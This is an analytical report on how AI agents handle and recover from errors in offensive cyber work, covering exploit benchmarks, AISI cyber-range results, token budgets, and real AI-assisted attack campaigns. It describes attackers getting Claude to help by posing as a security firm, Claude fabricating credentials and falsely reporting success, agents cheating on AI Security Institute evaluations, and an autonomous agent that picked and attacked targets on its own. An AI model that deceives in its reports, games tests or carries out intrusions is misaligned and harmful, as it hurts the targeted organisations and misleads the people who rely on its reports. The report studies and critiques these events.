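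Testing a model on flaws disclosed after its training cutoff prevents it from recalling them, but the same flaws may not be new to later models. Flaws that were new to GPT-4 in 2024 may well be in the training data of a 2026 model, along with the papers that discuss them. The rise on CVE-Bench from 12.5% to 90% could therefore include some recall, although nobody can tell how much from the scores alone, and newer benchmarks need protection that lasts longer.

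Nobody has published a complete exploit for many of the flaws in *ExploitGym*, so there is often no full answer to memorise. The agent that checks each success also looks for copies of known public exploits. Wang and colleagues compared two such checkers with human experts on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 checker agreed with the experts every time, while the Claude Opus 4.6 checker twice wrongly accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude checker scored the Mythos Preview runs, so Mythos Preview's count of 157 may be slightly too high.

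Because write-ups exist for the V8 flaws in *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley's grading program changes the memory layout and certain secret values in each of three rounds. It counts a step only if it works in all three. An attack program that contains a fixed value copied from a write-up or an earlier run fails in the next round. The grader rejected 429 submitted programs that relied on such values.

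This protects against copying, but an agent can still remember a method and work out the values itself. Lee and Brumley saw agents do this, and they compare it to the way human researchers use what they have read. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation, but one case suggests more than recall. Mythos Preview completed an attack by a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed in private and rejected as too complex to work reliably, so there was presumably no write-up of it for the model to learn from.

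Remembering a general method is less of a problem for recovery than remembering an answer, because the agent still has to make the method work on its target, where most of the errors occur. In *ExploitBench*, Mythos Preview typically gained limited control inside V8 within about 40 turns and finished the attack between turns 110 and 200, so it spent most of the turns in its successful runs on the final stages.

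### Google's November 2026 report

In mid-November 2026, Google reported that criminals had begun to automate the whole process, the first time it had seen attackers do so. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server, found by Google's analysts, running a system called exploit_agent that used several language models. Without human involvement, the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, looked for the flaw that the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. In September, Google had said that it had not yet observed fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

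These flaws were known, and the system could use the patches to locate them. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that an agent searching for an unknown flaw has to examine a whole program, whereas an agent working from a patch needs to read little more than the two versions of the code and the maker's notes. The patch thus helps exploit_agent in the way the description helped GPT-4 in 2024. It also removes much of the need to switch between kinds of attack, which was the earlier agent's weakness.

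The report contains little evidence about how well the system worked. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations the attackers had hit, or link any exploit written by the system to the stolen data. The server also contained scripts for guessing passwords, so the attackers may have got some of the data without using the exploits. A system that attacks many websites can be useful even if it fails on most of them, so its operator may never need it to diagnose a failed exploit.

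Google also found that many published exploits don't work. After PHP, a programming language behind many websites, received patches for two flaws on 21 October, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits for them that didn't work. Google attributes such exploits to language models, and defenders had to check each one. The number of working exploits isn't public, so the failure rate is unknown. Some of the people who posted the faulty ones may not have cared whether they worked.

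Broken demonstrations also cause problems for attack agents. An agent that searches the web for a known flaw may now find a published exploit that never worked on any system. When the exploit fails, the agent has to consider that the exploit is broken, as well as the usual possibilities that the agent made a mistake or that the target is different. An agent that trusts the publication will waste time looking for the problem in the target.

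## How results changed from 2024 to 2026

Most exploitation benchmarks date from 2025 or later and use different targets, so their scores can't be compared over time. AISI's tests on two cyber ranges show the change more clearly because they run successive models on the same targets. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network and faces no defenders.

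AISI's tests of single skills go back further. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could complete apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. Models first completed expert-level tasks, which typically need ten or more years, in 2025. Models from 2024 made little headway on The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI's chart of progress against tokens, the units of text that a model processes, shows GPT-4o's curve flattening early and the newest models' curves climbing steeply after 1 million tokens.

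### Complete runs of the two ranges

The table shows AISI's results from spring 2026, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The last row is for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Reported | Model | The Last Ones (32 steps) | Cooling Tower (7 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | No complete run, average of 16 steps | No complete run |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 runs complete, average of 22 steps | No complete run |
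| April and May | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in April, 3 of 10 in May | No complete run |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 runs complete | 3 of 10 runs complete |

These counts are rough because each model had only ten runs. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, their results would still differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers GPT-5.5's first result, which was 2 of 10. AISI reported 3 of 10 in May without explaining the difference.

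The averages in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* allow a rough estimate of where unfinished runs stopped. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across ten runs, including 96 in the three complete runs. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. This could reflect one difficult stretch near the middle of the range that Mythos Preview sometimes got through, or a mixture of early and late stops. AISI doesn't say what the agents were attempting when these runs ended.

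The token limit probably ended some of these runs while the agent was still advancing, which is different from failing to recover from an error. AISI found that Mythos Preview's average progress was still rising at 100 million tokens and expects it to keep rising with more.

The first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary IT systems, so AISI cautions against concluding that it is bad at attacking industrial equipment. The model might have lacked a workable idea at that point, or it might have tried one and misread why it failed. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* presents this as evidence that a later version of the same model can be markedly more capable, but doesn't describe what the newer checkpoint did differently.

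The Cooling Tower results also suggest that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. In April, Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range three times but never finished Cooling Tower, which has seven steps.

A completed run may also not mean that the agent carried out the intended attack, because an agent can reach the end of a range by exploiting a fault in the test. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is unclear whether cheating affected any of the runs in the table.

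### Zero Energy

AISI has since built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planned route to the goal. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the agent must gain administrative control of the research part of the network. The journalist Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

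AISI's report on Zero Energy gives the most direct description of recovery in any of its range tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and "built or repaired their own tools". AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Forming and testing hypotheses is roughly what the agent that guessed passwords 47 times failed to do. An agent on a network with no planned route will almost certainly reach dead ends, so the agents probably had to recover often to succeed in all 23 completed runs.

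A configuration error in the range may also explain this result. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. If the error opened up one route that worked fairly reliably, an agent that found it every time would need to recover from fewer errors than the design suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the claim about how hard the range was.

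Zero Energy was also easier to attack than a well-kept network. AISI used software updates from before September 2026 and had to switch off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. In September, Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true if Irregular's targets had fewer security gaps than Zero Energy.

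### RAND's retest of its own challenges

In a RAND study, participants had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges with the help of the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and participants, including those with some background in cybersecurity, almost never solved the harder challenges. RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every one of the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The agents' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge.

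The retest used newer models and also let them run their own commands. A person using a chatbot has to notice that something went wrong, decide what to paste into the chat, and carry out the advice correctly. Each repair takes minutes and may introduce a new mistake. An agent gets the error message directly and can try again within seconds. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from faster repairs that the older models could also have made if they had run as agents. Testing the August 2025 models in Claude Code would have shown how much.

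People stepped in during the agents' runs only to deal with hung processes, which are programs that neither finish nor report an error, so the agent has no output to react to. The agents apparently handled any other failures themselves. Sperisen and colleagues describe the oversight as minimal, but it still matters for the score, because a run that stalls until a person intervenes would count as a failure in an unattended test.

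One of the agents also used progress that a different model had left on a target. This saved time and money, so the low total cost partly reflects work the agent didn't have to do. Real systems can also contain traces of earlier break-ins, and Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents may be able to build on these. However, a success that builds on another model's progress is hard to interpret as a measure of recovery, because the second agent skipped some steps where it might have made errors.

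### New models and extended reasoning in the same scaffolds

Deng and colleagues came closer to changing only the model, because they ran the same five scaffolds with each model. On the web challenges, the average score rose from 32% with GPT-4o to 44% with GPT-5. PentestGPT and PentestAgent each gained 15 points, while VulnBot, which had the highest score with GPT-4o, gained 6.

The scaffolds also did better on longer attacks. Together, the five scaffolds took full control of 33 practice machines out of a possible 65, up from 25. On GOAD, the simulated company network, their total rose from 1 to 6 out of 25. These figures are the best of three trials, which favours models with more variable results. Most of the agents with GPT-5 still captured only one GOAD machine out of five, so switching to the newer model didn't fix whatever stopped them after the first success.

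Deng and colleagues then measured extended reasoning, in which the model writes out more of its thinking before it acts. They report that it added 6 to 10 points on the web challenges, which holds for 14 of their 15 comparisons. The exception was PentestGPT v2 with Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 3 points, and the average gain was about 7.5. Extended reasoning also added one or two practice machines to the total in every comparison. On GOAD, it added one machine in seven comparisons and none in the other eight.

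Extended reasoning raised scores more than a modest model update did. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored three points higher than GPT-5 in each of the four older scaffolds tested with both models. Turning it on raised GPT-5.2's scores by another seven to nine points. The comparison is imprecise because GPT-5 may have done some reasoning in the earlier experiment.

Extended reasoning could improve the first command, because the model thinks through the attack before starting, or it could help the model work out why a command failed. It also uses more tokens, as the bigger budgets in AISI's tests did, though on a smaller scale. Deng and colleagues report final scores for each mode but not how many errors the agents made or repaired, so the 7.5 points can't be divided between these effects.

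### What larger token budgets explain

AISI, RAND, and Deng and colleagues counted steps, solved challenges and captured machines, but not recoveries. Any estimate of how much of the change in results came from better recovery is therefore an inference. Of the possible causes, the size of the budget is the easiest to examine because evaluators control it.

For a long time, larger token budgets made little difference. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that many models soon stopped improving because they struggled to track the state of their work, recover from failures and plan far ahead. Models released since November 2025 can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI and Irregular found this separately on their own private challenges, with limits of 50 million tokens and 1,000 turns. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when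 the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

This is the only explanation in which AISI cites recovery as a limit on older models. AISI doesn't say how much it mattered compared with the other two weaknesses, and they are hard to tell apart, because an agent that has lost track of the work will also misdiagnose its errors. AISI also gave the agents a tool that compresses the record so more of it fits into the model's context, and says it can't precisely separate the effects of such tools from those of the models. But older models had the same kind of scaffold and gained less from the extra budget, which suggests the models account for much of the difference.

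Extra tokens can also raise success rates without any recovery. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, distinguishes between one long run, in which the agent can explore and fix its mistakes, and several shorter attempts in parallel. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, even if it never repairs anything. The counts for The Last Ones come from single long runs, so extra attempts can't explain those gains.

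A large token requirement doesn't necessarily mean that the agent made many errors either. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. But across AISI's own security tasks and a set of software tasks, even the successful run that used the fewest tokens used more when the task would take a person longer. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by roughly 1.6 to 2. AISI takes this as a sign that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, apart from any inefficiency. An attack that would take a person 20 hours may need tens of millions of tokens even when most of it goes right.

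Evaluators also used different budgets for different generations. In the April results for The Last Ones, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got at most 10 million tokens per run, compared with 100 million for the newest models. GPT-4o's progress flattened early, so a larger budget would probably not have changed its result much, while the newest models were able to make use of theirs. The difference in budget therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap between old and new models on this long range.

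### First attempts and repairs

Agents also improved when their token budget was fixed. AISI measures how long a task, in human expert time, a model can complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Under the same limit, Mythos Preview later solved all six of the tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Larger budgets cannot explain the improvement under the limit, so the newer models must have made fewer errors, repaired them with fewer tokens, or done the necessary work in fewer tokens.

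A tight token limit leaves less room for long repairs, so improvement there is more naturally explained by better first attempts. Agents have much more room at 50 million tokens, and for models released over the year to July 2026, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at that limit than at 2.5 million. Better recovery is most likely to show up in this difference. Longer plans or better memory could also explain it, but AISI points out that extra budget helps most on tasks where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, such as security, programming and mathematics. On a set of healthcare questions, where such feedback is weak or absent, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

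AISI and Irregular's measure of cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, gives a rough idea of when agents can no longer recover. The figure is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, and it falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, and AISI suggests that by then the extra turns only prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve. The budget at which the figure starts to rise therefore depends partly on how long agents can still rescue a run. If that budget is larger for newer models, they may be recovering better, but the increase could also come from harder tasks coming within reach.

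The two Mythos checkpoints had the same budget on a long attack, and the number of complete runs rose from 3 to 6. If that rise wasn't luck, then in the simple chain model the average reliability of a step rose from about 96.3% to 98.4%. The share of steps that failed and were never repaired would have more than halved. Either fewer errors or more repairs could explain that drop.

The Zero Energy results are ambiguous in the same way. Both Astra models succeeded every time, but Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably its fastest run. The newer model may have run into fewer dead ends or left them sooner. Its median run still used 73.1 million tokens, more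 than twice the minimum budget for The Last Ones, so it almost certainly didn't get everything right the first time. But some of that work was research to find a route through a network where AISI hadn't planned one, and neither the time nor the token count separates that research from error recovery.

AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. A model with a better average score can therefore still get stuck where an older one got past. An assessor who retests only the tasks that earlier models failed would miss this.

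## False success claims in the 2025 espionage campaign

False success claims hampered an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers used Anthropic's model Claude. Such claims are a bigger problem for attackers than for evaluators running capture-the-flag challenges, who can check an agent's success against a hidden string. Attackers in a real network have no such test, and for much of an intrusion they know only what the agent reports.

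### The campaign in Anthropic's account

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. MITRE ATT&CK uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus". The group ran Claude Code inside a framework that split each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of the model and kept track of progress. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

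The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic says it confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but gives no exact number. VentureBeat, which interviewed Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, put the number at four. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by saying the group breached at least 30 organisations, which contradicts Anthropic's account.

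The most quoted figure is that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and did not publish the calculation. The figure measures activity rather than results, since an agent that keeps repeating a failed login can send as many requests as one that is making progress.

People chose the targets and had to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen logins to move between machines, and the choice of data to take and keep. Anthropic estimates in its shorter announcement that people made four to six such decisions per campaign. If "campaign" means the attack on one target, 30 targets would have needed 120 to 180 decisions.

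Anthropic gives two examples of how the time divided:

| Stage | Claude working alone | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

If the short times are paired with each other and the long times with each other, the operator supplied about 3% to 5% of the total time in these examples, well below 10% to 20%. The rest of the human effort may have gone into choosing targets, running the framework or checking results, but Anthropic doesn't break it down.

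### Overstated and invented results

Anthropic says that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Its two examples are logins that didn't work and "critical discoveries" that turned out to be public information. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, testified in December 2025 that the model had also reported success when it had not succeeded (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

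Anthropic's descriptions of how often this happened don't quite agree. Graham told the committee that the models "frequently hallucinated", and he counted false logins among the hallucinations. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude "occasionally hallucinated credentials". None of the three accounts includes a count, so an outsider can't tell what share of the claims were false.

The false claims also differ in how easy they are to detect. An invalid login fails the first time anyone tries it. Someone has to know the subject or look it up to notice that a supposed secret is public information. An overstated finding can be even harder to detect because part of it is true. For example, a weakness may exist but be of no use to an intruder.

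### Why a false claim blocks recovery

An agent that treats its own false claim as true has no reason to correct it until a later step fails. Such mistakes had many chances to spread in GTG-1002's framework, which chose later requests based on earlier results. Claude also kept files of the services, logins and data it had found so that the operators could resume work after a break, and Anthropic believes that the group handed its continuing access to other teams. A false entry in those files would look the same as a true one, and the people who took over wouldn't have seen the output behind it. Anthropic doesn't trace any particular false claim through the campaign, so it isn't clear how far any of them spread.

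Suppose Claude records a password it never obtained, and the target rejects it. Claude might conclude that the owner changed the password, or that it belongs to another account or machine. These explanations all assume that the password was once real, so following any of them means looking for something that doesn't exist. The correct explanation, that Claude never obtained the password, contradicts its own notes.

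An invented result can also be a sign of an earlier failure. In Zhao and colleagues' command-line study, most fabrication began after the run could no longer recover. If Claude behaved similarly in the campaign, a made-up login would often mean it had already tried and failed to get a real one, and the operator would not learn about the failure or its cause.

Even a low rate of false claims adds up over a chain of steps. For example, if 5% of the successes an agent reports are false, and a task takes ten steps that each rely on the one before, the chance that all ten reports are true is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. If someone checks each report and catches and repairs four out of five false ones, the rate falls to 1% and the chance rises to about 90%. GTG-1002's operators reviewed the work at only a few points, after Claude had been working for hours, so a false claim made early in a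 stage could affect everything up to the next review.

### What checking cost the operators

Anthropic says the attackers had to carefully validate all claimed results. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this took more of the operators' time and limited how effective the operation was. Neither estimates how many hours the validation took.

Graham's preliminary estimate was that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. That fits the lower end of Anthropic's range for the human share of the effort, because if people supply 10% of the effort, each does about ten people's work. At 20%, each does about five people's work. So if checking Claude's claims doubled the human share from 10% to 20%, it would have halved the attackers' gain from the model. This calculation is crude because Anthropic doesn't define "effort".

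Checking also causes delays. Claude sent several requests per second at its busiest, but Klein told CyberScoop that it did not test the systems it had found until a person had reviewed the list. He also said that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, so results that were ready on a Friday evening may well have waited until Monday.

The operator's reviews seem to have been short. In Anthropic's first example, the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude one to four hours, which is enough time to read a summary but not to repeat the work. The framework also had an automated way of confirming that an exploit had worked, which would have caught some false claims without relying on the model's reading of the output. Checking whether a stolen document is already public would be much harder to automate.

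Readers can easily accept a claim they haven't checked. According to The Stack, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote in 2024 that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code. The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience. Defenders also have to check claims when people publish exploits that don't work, as hundreds did for PHP in 2026.

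### Missing evidence and the dispute over autonomy

Much of the criticism of Anthropic concerned what it left out. CyberScoop reports that the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to recognise an attack. He also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing tools already detect them. Another specialist, who writes as djnn, objected that Anthropic had not named the tools or said what information the group took, so little of the account could be verified. The Stack, which quotes djnn, contrasts this with a report the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier.

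Volexity did publish technical traces when it judged that another group, also believed to be linked to China, was using language models. Part of its evidence was that the attackers had made "nonsensical decisions". In that case, outsiders could see mistakes that nobody on the attackers' side had caught.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the recipients included other AI developers. Private sharing is a reasonable answer to the complaint that defenders got nothing to work with, but it doesn't help outsiders check how much of the attack Claude carried out, or how well.

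Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign. But according to CyberScoop, she noted that outsiders did not know where the model had hallucinated, how often people had stepped in or how reliable the results were. An assessment of how well the model recovered from errors would need this information.

Anthropic says that it validated the successful intrusions, but it doesn't explain how. It could see only the use of its own model, and its analysts used Claude extensively to go through the data. Some of the evidence about the intrusions may therefore be Claude's own reports of what it had done, which Anthropic found unreliable. The organisations that Anthropic notified could have confirmed or denied some of those reports.

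Anthropic has also varied its emphasis when describing how independently Claude worked. Its announcement calls the campaign a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", and that building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. Both descriptions can be true if the 80% to 90% figure covers only the work done after the framework was built, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it does.

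Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, also doubted Anthropic's figure, asking in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with refusals and nonsense. But the figure is the share of the work that Claude did, regardless of quality. Claude could have done 90% of the work and got a lot of it wrong, which would fit both Anthropic's description and Tentler's experience.

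Ars Technica points out that only a few of about 30 attacks succeeded and suggests that the attackers might have done better with more human involvement, but nobody has the comparison needed to test this. The success rate is also hard to interpret because Anthropic interrupted the campaign. It detected the group within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and banned accounts over the following ten days. Some attempts may have failed because of the model's errors, and others because the targets had good defences or the attackers lost their accounts. A low success rate may still be acceptable to a group whose operators can each attack many organisations at once.

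A few critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models out of existence. Admitting that Claude made up results would have done little to further that aim, which is some reason to trust the admission more than Anthropic's claim that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

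### Misjudged results in a controlled test

No counts or logs accompany these false claims, so tests on practice targets are a better place to see how they arise. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their agent, Intentest, against five others on web challenges from real capture-the-flag competitions. All six ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, with at most 40 turns per challenge. The researchers then read the failure logs of VulnBot, the best of the other five.

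In several cases, VulnBot judged a stage successful when it had only worked out how the attack might go, without retrieving the hidden string. This resembles the false reports of success that Graham described. VulnBot also made the opposite mistake when it had command-line access to the target but concluded that the attack had failed, and it took a detour that roughly doubled the number of rounds. Its successful runs averaged 23.6 rounds, so a run of that length would hit the 40-round limit and count as a failure if it doubled.

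Wang and colleagues found related errors in how VulnBot tracked its work. On long tasks it sometimes confused its own machine with the target and searched for the string in the wrong place. In another case the string appeared in the middle of a long output, but the model's summary noted only that it had collected some information. VulnBot also rechecked strings it had already retrieved and raised false alarms. Checking more often doesn't necessarily reduce mistakes if the model doing the checking has the same unreliable memory.

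Human review protects attackers against false successes but not false failures. GTG-1002's operators reviewed findings when Claude had enough evidence to propose the next step, and they could reject a false success then. If Claude had wrongly written off a target or a login, it would have had nothing to propose, and the operators might never have heard about it. Anthropic doesn't mention any false failures in the campaign, but it would have had a much harder time spotting them than false successes.

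Wang and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred. They argue that most of VulnBot's failed runs ended through its own judgement, citing their average length of 32.8 rounds, which is below the limit of 40. The average doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if 64% of the failed runs had used all 40 rounds and the rest had stopped at 20. Intentest's failed runs averaged about 34 rounds, and the researchers attribute those failures to the difficulty of the challenges.

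The VulnBot logs are evidence that agents were still misjudging their results in 2026, at least with that scaffold. They can't show whether fabrication has become rarer since the espionage campaign. That would require comparing the share of reported successes that were false for older and newer models on similar work. Anthropic published no such rate for 2025, so there is no baseline for later campaigns.

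### Whether explicit state tracking helped

Intentest tries to prevent these errors by keeping the state of the attack in a graph outside the model's context. The graph contains facts and intentions. The agent can add a fact only after it has carried out an action and verified the result, so an idea for an attack can't count as a completed step. Each intention has to start from facts already in the graph.

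Intentest solved twice as many challenges as VulnBot. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Agent | Easy (of 11) | Medium (of 11) | Hard (of 12) | All (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 11 | 10 | 9 | 30 (88.2%) |
| VulnBot | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 (44.1%) |
| Claude Code | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 (41.2%) |
| Pentest-R1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 (35.3%) |
| PentestGPT | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 (29.4%) |
| PentestAgent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (8.8%) |

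Claude Code's failures on the hard challenges show another form of false failure. Those runs averaged 20.5 rounds, so many stopped long before the limit. Intentest solved nine of the same twelve challenges, so most of them were solvable.

Since all the agents used the same model, the differences must come mostly from the scaffolds. It is less clear which part of the scaffold was responsible. Wang and colleagues couldn't remove the graph, because the rest of Intentest depends on it, and VulnBot also differs from Intentest in its tools and in how it organises its agents. They acknowledge the comparison is "corroborating rather than conclusive", although elsewhere they call the graph the decisive factor.

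The researchers could also remove the component that recommends the next move based on past attacks. Without it, Intentest solved exactly the same challenges but needed an average of 11 rounds per success instead of 7, and 18.3 instead of 9.4 on the hard challenges. The recommendations draw on public reports of past attacks, and a few of these might have described the test challenges despite the researchers' efforts to filter them out. Such a leak can't explain the 30 successes, because the agent solved the same challenges without the recommendations. That leaves the graph, the scheduling software, and the tools as possible explanations.

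The graph-based explanation is plausible because a reliable record of verified facts should prevent most of VulnBot's errors. But the people who classified those errors also built the system meant to fix them. A more convincing test would give VulnBot the same store of facts, or let Intentest record results without verifying them, and then count the false successes and false failures in each version.

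Like the database in PentestGPT v2, the graph can preserve false findings. Intentest's facts are permanent, so the agent can't withdraw one that it verified by mistake. Wang and colleagues don't report how many false facts entered the graph. An agent that could mark a fact as doubtful after a later step failed would have a better chance of finding the original mistake.

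## Two agent-run campaigns against real targets in 2026

Anthropic never published the logs of the espionage campaign, so outsiders can't follow Claude's decisions step by step. Two campaigns from 2026 left better records because the attackers' systems were open to anyone who found them. In the first, an agent tried to exploit two known vulnerabilities but didn't break into any systems. In the second, agents broke into more than 100 websites. In both campaigns, agents tried a different approach after an attempt failed.

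### One session on 7 May 2026

In July 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, described a Chinese-speaking operator who ran a DeepSeek model in a scaffold called Hermes Agent and gave it instructions through Telegram. The agent could search for systems exposed to the internet, download published attack code and run it. It had accidentally exposed its operator's files, and Unit 42 recovered the log of a single session from them. Unit 42 found no instructions from the operator after the initial task, so the agent apparently made the later decisions itself.

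The agent started with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations online, and a scan identified one as vulnerable. The attack failed because it required a particular configuration that this installation didn't have. The agent wrote that it was stuck and that the number of exploitable installations was "probably 0". It then decided to look for flaws that affected more systems.

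The agent then counted the online installations of ten product families and looked through popular attack code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It chose n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, which had 647,017 installations worldwide and a flaw with the highest possible severity rating. The attack code had 258 bookmarks on GitHub, which the agent took as a sign that attackers were using it widely.

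The agent sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations in China and probed about 40. Most didn't respond, but three were running vulnerable versions. One of these had three web forms, but all three required a login, and the attack needed a form that anyone could use without one. The agent noticed the login requirement only when it looked at the attack code again. It then scanned more than 50 other Chinese installations and found no open forms before the end of the log.

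| Obstacle or decision | The agent's response | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The first attack failed on a vulnerable server | It identified the missing setting | Correct diagnosis |
| Few other installations were available | It dropped the product and surveyed ten families | Reasonable pivot |
| It needed a new flaw to attack | It chose by severity and popularity, then checked versions but not settings | Pivot that repeated the earlier mistake |
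| The forms on the second product required a login | It reread the attack code and found the requirement | Correct diagnosis, but late |
| That server offered no open form | It looked for the same opening on more than 50 others | Repetition on new targets |

The agent diagnosed its two failures well, giving the same reasons for them as Unit 42 does, and nothing in the session resembles PentestGPT's 47 rounds of password guessing. Its last move was to repeat itself, which was sensible because a different owner might have left a form open and each check took very little effort.

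The agent's weakest decision was its choice of the second flaw. It had just learned that a vulnerable version isn't enough, because the owner's settings can block the attack. It then chose its next flaw by severity, popularity and number of installations, none of which indicates how owners set up the product. It announced that one n8n version was "vulnerable to both" flaws in the attack before checking for an open form, although the attack code it already had required one. In terms of the four acts of recovery, the agent noticed and diagnosed its first error but revised its approach only superficially, because it switched products while still assuming that a vulnerable version was enough.

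### The operator's own attacks

The operator also attacked other products by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the operator stole data from three organisations through one product and ran commands on 11 systems through another. The results of attacks on 12 more systems are unconfirmed. The operator attacked one target, a government body in Malaysia, over several days, adjusting the attack and later using a proxy to hide. In the recovered session, the agent never spent comparable effort on a single target.

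These successes aren't good evidence that the person recovered from errors better than the agent. The operator attacked different flaws, which may have needed fewer special settings, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many manual attempts failed before one worked. The "manual" attacks may also have involved a model. The operator had given Codex full access to the folders for developing attack code, and Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns notable. No Codex chat logs survived that could show whether the operator used it in those attacks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the operator.

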